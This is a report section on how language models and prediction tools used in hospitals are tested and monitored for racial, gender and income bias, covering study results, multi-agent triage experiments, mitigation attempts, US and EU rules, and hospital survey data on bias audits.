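A hospital that can't run a large trial can still measure the steps that come before patient outcomes, such as how quickly clinicians respond to flags. In the invented example at the start of this section, clinicians reached 90% of flagged patients in group A within an hour but only 70% in group B. About 60 flagged patients in each group would be enough to detect that gap with 80% power, compared with the thousands needed to detect a difference in deaths.

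## How are language models used in medicine tested for bias?

A large language model generates text using patterns learned from a vast collection of writing. In medicine, it can draft a clinical note, answer a patient's message or suggest how urgently someone in an emergency department needs care. To test a model for bias, researchers usually give it the same case several times, changing only how they describe the patient, and check whether the answer changes.

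### What changes when the output is text

A hospital can compare a readmission model's risk score with one recorded outcome. A discharge letter written by a language model has no single correct version to compare it with, because many different letters would be acceptable, and it has no decision threshold. It can also be unfair in ways that are hard to count, for example if its wording casts doubt on one patient's account of their pain. Researchers often avoid these problems by asking the model for a structured answer, such as a triage level from 1 to 5. These answers are easy to compare, but they leave out the wording that clinicians and patients would read.

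A language model's answer also depends on settings unrelated to the patient. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) compared two copies of Google's Gemma 3 12B, a compressed one run on the researchers' own computer and a fuller one run through an online service. The online copy recommended the higher opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often. The software and prompt format also differed, so the cause is unclear. Companies can also change the models they host without notice. An audit therefore applies only to the version, instructions and settings that the hospital tested.

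### The paired test, step by step

1. Choose the cases, leaving out any in which the patient's identity should change the answer. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of emergency triage, excludes pregnancy and prostate complaints when it swaps the patient's gender.
2. Make copies of each case that differ in one detail, such as "Black" instead of "White", or an added phrase about housing or income.
3. Send each copy to the model separately, with the same instructions.
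4. Send every copy several times, to measure how often the answer changes when nothing in the case has changed.
5. Compare the copies of each case, count the changes in each direction, and correct for the number of comparisons.

Since the rest of the case is identical, a consistent difference in the model's answers must come from the changed words. The test doesn't need a correct diagnosis to compare against, so it avoids the problem of illnesses that doctors never recorded.

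Many researchers skip step 4. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran identical cases ten times each and found that a model's decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

They also show why the number of changed answers is weak evidence. Suppose a model recommends admission with probability p for the White version of a case and q for the Black version. The chance that one answer to each version will differ is

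p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (q − p)².

The part in square brackets is noise, and only the last term comes from bias. If p is 30% and q is 40%, we would expect 460 changed answers in 1,000 cases, 450 of them due to noise. The bias is easier to see in the direction of the changes, because the model would admit only the Black version in 280 cases and only the White version in 180.

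Young and Matthews, who also wrote *EQUITRIAGE*, report that swapping the patient's gender changed the triage level in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases, depending on the model. The study did not repeat runs on four of its five models, so some of those changes may be noise. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) reduces noise by having each model always pick the most likely next word. This doesn't always work, as one hosted model in Bellibatlu and colleagues' study still gave different answers with its randomness set to zero.

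### What the largest tests found

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a test of nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each presented with 32 different patient backgrounds. The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income, and more often advised no further tests for those described as low-income. They also recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

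Some of the same researchers then tested GPT-5 on 500 cases and found no improvement over the older GPT-4o (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025, *New Model, Old Risks?*). GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case for several LGBTQIA+ labels, whereas GPT-4o did so in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups. GPT-5 also rated several marginalised groups as more urgent while recommending fewer advanced tests for them.

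Results on pain treatment are more encouraging. A 2021 test found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients differently by race and gender. In November 2026, Young and Matthews gave 50 cases from that test, and six of their own, to 17 newer models. They tested 24 configurations of these models, using different settings, and collected 58,080 answers. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. On the 50 cases, average pain ratings differed by at most 0.17 points on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids is weaker, because gaps of up to about 16 percentage points remain possible for some groups and models.

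When the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons within each model separately, six differences were significant, and all six favoured Black patients. The differences between models were far larger. For a White man, one model recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of its answers and another in 93%.

*Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* tested whether adding race or sex to the prompt changed the recommendations of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 25,380 assessments of 705 dental X-rays. All three models changed some recommendations, but the largest effect was under 6% of the distance between two answer categories. The pattern of changes differed between models.

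Newer models are not consistently fairer. The racial gap in pain treatment seems to have shrunk since GPT-3, but GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o in emergency cases. In another kind of test, researchers ask a model to invent typical patients with a disease and compare them with real ones. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 overrepresented Black patients in conditions stereotypically associated with them, with median errors of 44% and 31%, compared with 15% for GPT-4, according to Scimex's *New AI models still reproduce racial and gender stereotypes in medicine*.

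The results also depend on which details researchers change. Young and Matthews cite a triage study in which mentioning homelessness, psychiatric history or substance use changed patients' priority in harmful ways, but mentioning race, language or insurance did not.

### When identity shows through language, name or history

Records and messages often reveal a patient's race or gender indirectly. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four cues: a stated race or gender, a first name, African American dialect and earlier conversations with the model. They sent 14.8 million prompts to three models, including GPT-5.2, asking for medical, legal or salary advice. The medical prompts described symptoms and asked whether to seek care.

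In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least two cues gave clearly opposite results about which racial group the model favoured. A test with a single cue disagreed with the majority of cues about a third of the time. This rate measures inconsistency rather than error, because the majority may be wrong, but one cue still can't establish which group a model favours.

A model can also treat people differently without identifying their race. OLMo 2, one of the three models, never identified a user as Black from dialect when asked, yet dialect produced larger gaps in its advice than in that of the other two. A test that only states the patient's race would miss this effect. Such a test can also exaggerate bias, since *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that highly explicit cues produce larger gaps than subtle ones.

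A model may react to a particular name rather than to the group it represents. In Young and Matthews's study, the compressed copy of Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's. They used two names for each group, and nearly all of the difference came from one of the White men's names, Greg Baker. If that had been the only name for White men, the test would have suggested a bias against them.

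### Teams of models: "Disparity Laundering"

Some developers combine several copies of a model into a team, expecting discussion to correct individual mistakes. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether discussion also corrects bias. For each of five models (Qwen3, Mistral, MedGemma, Phi-4 and Llama), they built teams of five identical copies and arranged each team in four ways. The teams rated 120 real emergency cases from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The versions of a case with a Black patient and a White patient differed by one word.

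Each copy first answered alone, then revised its answer twice after reading some of the others' answers. In response to a final request, the model combined the five answers into one decision.

| Arrangement | Whose answers each copy reads | Extra urgency for the Black version, in triage levels (range across the five models) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared pool | All the others' | 0.025 to 0.069 |
| Ring | Its two neighbours' | 0.019 to 0.058 |
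| Chain | The previous copy's | 0.039 to 0.064 |
| Hub | The hub reads all the others', and they read only the hub's | 0.025 to 0.050 |

All 20 teams rated the Black version of the cases as more urgent on average, but the gaps were small. Qwen3's shared-pool team made 360 pairs of decisions and rated the Black version more urgent in 23 and the White version more urgent in 6, a net difference of (23 − 6)/360, or 0.047 levels. The researchers ran each team three times. The Black version was rated more urgent on average in 57 of the 60 runs, and the other three showed no gap. Every run used the same 120 cases, so the runs are not independent confirmations. No team arrangement was the fairest for every model.

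The researchers call this "disparity laundering" because each decision looks reasonable by itself. A doctor who reviews a Black patient's rating of 2 has no reason to object, because the doctor never sees that the same patient described as White got a 3. Comparing accuracy did not reveal the problem either. The models tended to rate patients as less urgent than the hospital had, so the extra urgency brought some ratings closer to the hospital's. The average error for the two versions differed by at most 0.034 levels. When the researchers asked two of the models to explain their decisions, none of the 1,983 explanations from runs where the decisions differed mentioned race.

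However, a paired test of a single copy would have found the racial shift. Working alone, the models rated the two versions differently in 6% to 11% of comparisons, mostly rating the Black version as more urgent. Checks that looked at one version at a time missed this. Testing the whole team is still worthwhile because, for every model, discussion did not shrink the gap in at least one arrangement. Qwen3 also developed an imaging gap that favoured men during discussions in the hub arrangement, though it showed no such gap when working alone or in its final decisions. That finding is tentative, since it rests on ten cases chosen because the gap had changed.

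### Is a more urgent rating a benefit?

A more urgent rating could help a Black patient get care sooner. *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026) notes that, in observational studies, staff gave Black and Hispanic patients less urgent ratings than White patients with the same complaint. Those studies can't show whether the ratings were wrong, but if staff do underrate the urgency of Black patients' conditions, the models' shift toward more urgent ratings might offset part of the error.

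Because the shift depends on a word in the description, it can raise ratings that were already right as well as those that staff had set too low. A patient whose rating is wrongly raised may have unnecessary tests while a sicker patient waits longer. Researchers can't use the hospital's own ratings to determine which increases were right, because those ratings may contain the same human bias. They would need to know what happened to the patients afterwards.

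### Do instructions, fine-tuning or removing identity help?

Wang and colleagues told the model to ignore race when it combined the five ratings and, in a separate test, removed race from the text it read at that step. Neither change altered any team's gap by more than about 0.02 levels, because the gap was already present in the five ratings. Telling every copy of the model to set aside stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of the 20 teams.

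Removing race before any copy read the case made the versions of the patient identical, which necessarily eliminated the gap, and accuracy hardly changed. Another approach gave each copy a different version of the patient, so that the discussion mixed them. In the shared pool, the gap between the copies that saw the Black and White versions was 67% to 94% smaller than the ordinary team's gap. In the chain, a substantial gap remained, and for three models it was larger than the ordinary team's.

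But real records contain proxies for race, and Wang and colleagues cite *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) as evidence that bias persists when race is removed and only the proxies remain. Removing sex or age could also hide information the doctor needs.

Asking language models to reason step by step may reduce bias. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* analysed 123,552 answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It found ten significant differences in accuracy between demographic groups when the models were given basic instructions, but none when they were asked to reason step by step. Overall accuracy was similar. However, counting significant differences is a crude measure, because a gap can lose statistical significance while barely shrinking.

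Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on selected examples. Researchers have proposed using it to make answers depend less on a patient's identity. A hospital can do this only if the vendor allows it, and would have to repeat the paired tests afterwards. The evidence is clearer for using fine-tuned models to detect biased wording. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* reports that a fine-tuned Llama 3 model classified intensive care notes with 97.2% accuracy, and with 97.9% accuracy at a second health system.

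### Monitoring tools that write notes or answer patients

Hospitals have published little about how they monitor language models for bias. The closest research concerns stigmatising terms in notes, such as "drug addict" or "non-compliant". *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* points out that staff can copy such terms from one note to the next, where they influence other clinicians.

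Language models that haven't been fine-tuned can be poor at identifying stigmatising language. In a study described by George Mason University (2026), the largest model identified 94% of stigmatising language but correctly cleared only 47% of the other text. The smallest identified 2% and cleared 99.7%. At these rates, if 200 of 10,000 notes contained stigmatising language, the largest model would flag 188 of them and about 5,200 others, and the smallest would find four. Giving the models an example improved their accuracy. Even a model that identified all stigmatising language would not detect that a note had left out a patient's symptoms.

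A hospital could run a fixed set of paired cases every month and whenever the vendor announces a change. The computing cost is low, since Young and Matthews paid less than $15 for 37,440 answers from 12 configurations of hosted models. For a tool that drafts notes, the hospital could also compare how often clinicians correct errors or add missing symptoms for each group of patients. For a tool that answers patients, staff could review a random sample of conversations in each language and check whether equally serious symptoms received equally urgent advice. The sample should include conversations that ended without a staff member, because otherwise staff might not notice if the tool told someone with an emergency to stay at home.

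## Who is required to audit and monitor, and how much of it is done?

None of the main U.S. federal rules requires a hospital to measure a prediction model's performance separately for each patient group. In surveys, most hospitals that use such models say they check at least some of them for bias, but the surveys include little detail about what those checks cover. These were the main duties in early December 2026.

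| Rule | Whom it binds | What they must do | Does it require a subgroup test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act | Hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funds | Make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age or similar inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination | No |
| Certification of health record software (this part ends on December 28, 2026) | Companies that sell certified record software | Disclose 31 facts about the predictive models they supply, and manage the models' risks | Only a fairness result on the developer's own test data |
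| FDA device rules | Manufacturers of AI medical devices | Show that the device is safe and effective, and report serious harm | Guidance recommends it |
| EU AI Act (duties for medical devices not yet in force) | Manufacturers and, to a lesser extent, hospitals | Examine data for bias, document accuracy and monitor the device in use | In effect yes, but the manufacturer chooses the groups |

### Discrimination law binds the hospital

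*Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, applies Section 1557's ban on discrimination to the tools clinicians use to make decisions. A hospital must make reasonable efforts to identify which of its tools use protected characteristics, such as race or age, as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. Hospitals had to comply by May 2025, according to the American College of Radiology.

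The rule does not specify a test, and what counts as reasonable depends partly on the hospital's size and resources. The National Law Review explains that the rule also exempts tools for billing, staffing and patient scheduling that are unrelated to clinical decisions. A model that predicts missed appointments could therefore be exempt, even if a clinic uses it to double-book the patients who find it hardest to travel.

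Checking a model's inputs for protected characteristics is an unreliable way to find bias. The cost-based algorithm used age and sex, so a hospital would have had to list it, but it didn't use race, and nothing in its inputs suggested racial bias. A hospital might not have to list a model that used only blood results and past spending, although the general ban on discrimination would still cover it.

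It is unclear how strictly the government will enforce the rule. The American College of Radiology reported that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had taken down several compliance resources and gone through a large reorganisation. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the wider regulation that concern gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirms that the other parts remain in force, including the section on decision support tools.

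KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes another 2026 change that may matter more, an HHS rule under Title VI, the civil rights law on race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. The rule ends the department's use of disparate impact, the principle that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it harms one group more than others. Most biased models cause harm this way. Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so it may become harder to act against a hospital whose model misses more Black patients without using race as an input.

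### Software companies are about to lose a duty

Since January 2025, companies that sell federally certified health record software have had to publish a "model card" for each predictive model they supply. The card lists 31 facts, including who paid for the model, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that the card must disclose whether the model uses demographic data or information about patients' social circumstances. The requirement covers only models that the record company supplies, not those that hospitals buy elsewhere or build.

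According to the official guide *Decision support interventions* (2024), a card has to include a measure of fairness on data from the same source as the training data, but the company can mark results from other sources, or from the hospital's own patients, as unavailable. The company also decides how to measure fairness. The Stanford opioid model showed no significant gaps at Stanford but did among veterans, and a card could meet these requirements with the Stanford result alone.

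A new rule, HTI-5, abolishes the cards and the duty to manage the models' risks. It takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The rule also ends federal checks on whether these companies monitor their models for drift, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026).

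The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria. It ultimately removed 14, but still dropped the model cards. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule, summarises the agency's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the discrimination rule. The law firm Reed Smith reports that at the proposal stage the agency also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility.

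A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the cards' main readers had always been the hospital staff who choose, approve and oversee models, not bedside clinicians. This is a good objection, because an audit team needs a list of training data even though a nurse answering an alert has no use for one. Neither side seems to have measured whether committees used the cards.

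The two federal rules also interact, because a hospital's duty to make reasonable efforts depends partly on what the developer has told it about a model. Once the cards are gone, hospitals that don't ask developers for this information will know less and may find it easier to argue that they could not have known of a problem.

### Medical devices in the United States and Europe

The FDA regulates only models that count as medical devices, and many of the prediction tools built into health records don't. Its January 2025 draft guidance recommends that manufacturers seeking authorisation for an AI device submit results for demographic subgroups and a plan for monitoring performance after launch. Neither this guidance nor the FDA's advice on subgroup tests in predetermined change control plans is binding, although the agency can withhold authorisation if the evidence is too weak.

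Manufacturers are legally required to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices. These reports are poorly suited to finding bias, because a missed diagnosis in one patient looks like an ordinary error, and a gap between groups appears only when someone compares many patients.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require manufacturers of high-risk systems, which include most AI medical devices, to examine their data for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination. Their technical documents must give the system's accuracy for the specific groups it is meant to serve. Manufacturers will also have to monitor the system after launch, and hospitals will have to follow the manufacturer's instructions for monitoring it. The Act doesn't name the groups or set a minimum number of patients or a maximum gap between groups.

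These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted set them to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028. The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to collect evidence on how their devices perform in use, but it includes no specific test for bias between groups.

### What hospitals report doing

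The best figures on hospitals' own checks come from an annual survey by the American Hospital Association. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. The table shows what those hospitals said about evaluating their models. The 2023 survey had no question about monitoring.

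| Share of hospitals using predictive AI that evaluated | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Some or a few models for bias | 29% | 17% |
| Any models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Any models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Any models after launch | Not asked | 79% |

This explains why people quote two very different figures for 2023. A study in *Health Affairs*, reported by MedTech Dive, put the share of hospitals that checked for bias at 44%, and its researchers were concerned that the other 56% were not systematically protecting patients. The 44% matches the hospitals that checked all or most of their models. Another 29% checked some or a few, which brings the total to 73%. The total for 2024 was 74%, so comparing that figure with the 44% greatly overstates the improvement. Hospitals that already checked some models extended the work to more of them, but hardly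 any others started.

In 2024, 21% of hospitals said they did not know whether anyone had checked their models for bias, even though the survey usually goes to the chief information officer, who should know best. If the 21% and the 74% are shares of the same total, as they appear to be, only about 5% said they had checked none.

### Which hospitals do least

| Type of hospital | Use predictive AI (2024) | Of those, check all or most models for bias (2023) | Of those, check all or most models for bias (2024) |
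|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a larger system | 86% | 46% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 30% | 31% |
| Urban | 81% | 47% | 61% |
| Rural | 56% | 37% | 50% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 50% | 41% | 47% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 35% | 43% |

Hospitals in larger systems improved by 16 percentage points between the two years, while independent hospitals barely changed. Among hospitals using predictive AI, those in a system were also more likely to evaluate all or most of their models after launch (62%, compared with 38% of independent hospitals).

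The gap matters most for patients with no other hospital nearby. Critical access hospitals have about 25 beds or fewer and are usually at least 35 miles from the next hospital. They also have the least data, so even their largest patient groups could take many years to produce enough events for a reliable comparison. Encouraging such a hospital to run its own subgroup audit would therefore achieve little.

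Even so, most of the hospitals that don't check all or most of their models belong to larger systems, because there are more system hospitals and they use predictive AI more often. Applying the percentages to the hospitals that answered, without the survey's weighting, gives about 530 system hospitals and 120 independent ones. The survey doesn't record types of patient, so it can't show whether Black or poor patients are more likely to be treated at hospitals that don't check their models.

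### What counts as an "evaluation for bias"?

The survey asked what share of models had "been evaluated using data from your hospital or health system" for bias. Its example was equal false positive rates across patients grouped by race, condition or other characteristics. A hospital could truthfully answer "all models" if it had compared false positive rates for men and women once, before launch, but that comparison would not show how many patients the models missed. The survey didn't ask which groups the hospital compared, how many patients were in them, what it found or whether it changed anything.

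A hospital can count an evaluation that used data from its whole health system. This probably makes evaluation at hospitals in large systems look better than it is, since Wang, Weiner and colleagues found that gaps in readmission models varied between hospitals in the same state. For-profit hospitals reported unusually high and uniform rates, with 83% evaluating all or most models for accuracy, 83% for bias and 81% after launch. A few large companies own many of these hospitals, so the figures may reflect a few head-office policies more than work done at each site.

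"Monitoring" is just as broad. The question didn't mention patient groups, so Mayo Clinic's system for monitoring its palliative care model would count, although none of the system's screens compares groups. The 79% is therefore an upper limit on the share of hospitals that monitor any model for new gaps between groups, and the true share could be far lower.

About half of the hospitals surveyed in 2024 responded. Chang and colleagues adjusted for differences in size, ownership and location, but hospitals more interested in AI may still have been more likely to respond. Concern about biased algorithms could also have led hospitals to overstate their checks, according to MedTech Dive.

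### What device makers publish

A hospital that can't run its own tests will rarely find the manufacturer's results by race or ethnicity in a device's public documents. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined these documents for 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people tested, so at most 3.6% could have included results for each group. Only 9% included a prospective study to follow the device after launch.

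Manufacturers may have given the FDA more information than it published, so these figures cover only the testing that hospitals can see, which may be less than was done. Most of the devices analyse medical images, and publication may be better or worse for models that predict readmission or deterioration.

### Who should do the work?

The case for making vendors responsible is that they know things a hospital can't easily find out, such as which label they used and whose records they trained on, and that one vendor's test can serve hundreds of customers. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the model cards to nutrition labels in a letter to the agency that plans to drop them. Vendors object to the cost of federal requirements, and the EHR Association (2026), which represents health record software companies, welcomed several of HTI-5's changes without singling out the cards. Vendors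 can also fairly say that they don't control the decision threshold, the number of nurses or what staff do after an alert.

The case for making the hospital responsible is that it has the outcome data, decides how to use the score, and is the party bound by discrimination law. Nonalgorithmic argues that, now that the federal duty is gone, hospitals should require the 31 facts in their purchase contracts and ask for them again at every update. Runquist's paper for health system leaders includes sample contract clauses, a pre-purchase checklist, and a lighter version of the approach for small and safety-net systems. But contract terms protect patients only if the hospital can insist on them. A large system can threaten to buy elsewhere, while a 25-bed hospital probably has to accept the vendor's standard terms.

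Supporters of a stronger role for regulators can point to Medicare's trial of AI in prior authorisation, in which an insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so the clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. Medicare also sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors in the trial's first three months. The public learned this only because a campaign group sued for the records, and the figures are not broken down by patient group. The trial shows that a government agency can check vendors' work, but this does little to help hospitals choose a model if the agency doesn't publish the results.

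In June 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reported that the health sector wanted more support from HHS for evaluating AI tools. But four months later, HTI-5 reduced what vendors must disclose.

Another proposal is a network of shared laboratories that would test models for many hospitals at once. They could pool records from hundreds of sites, which is the only realistic way to get enough events for small groups or small hospitals. But a pooled result may not hold at every hospital, and a laboratory can't measure how quickly a hospital's nurses respond to an alert. A workable split would be for the laboratories to compare small groups and for each hospital to do the checks that need few patients, such as counting missing inputs and reviewing the cases the model missed.
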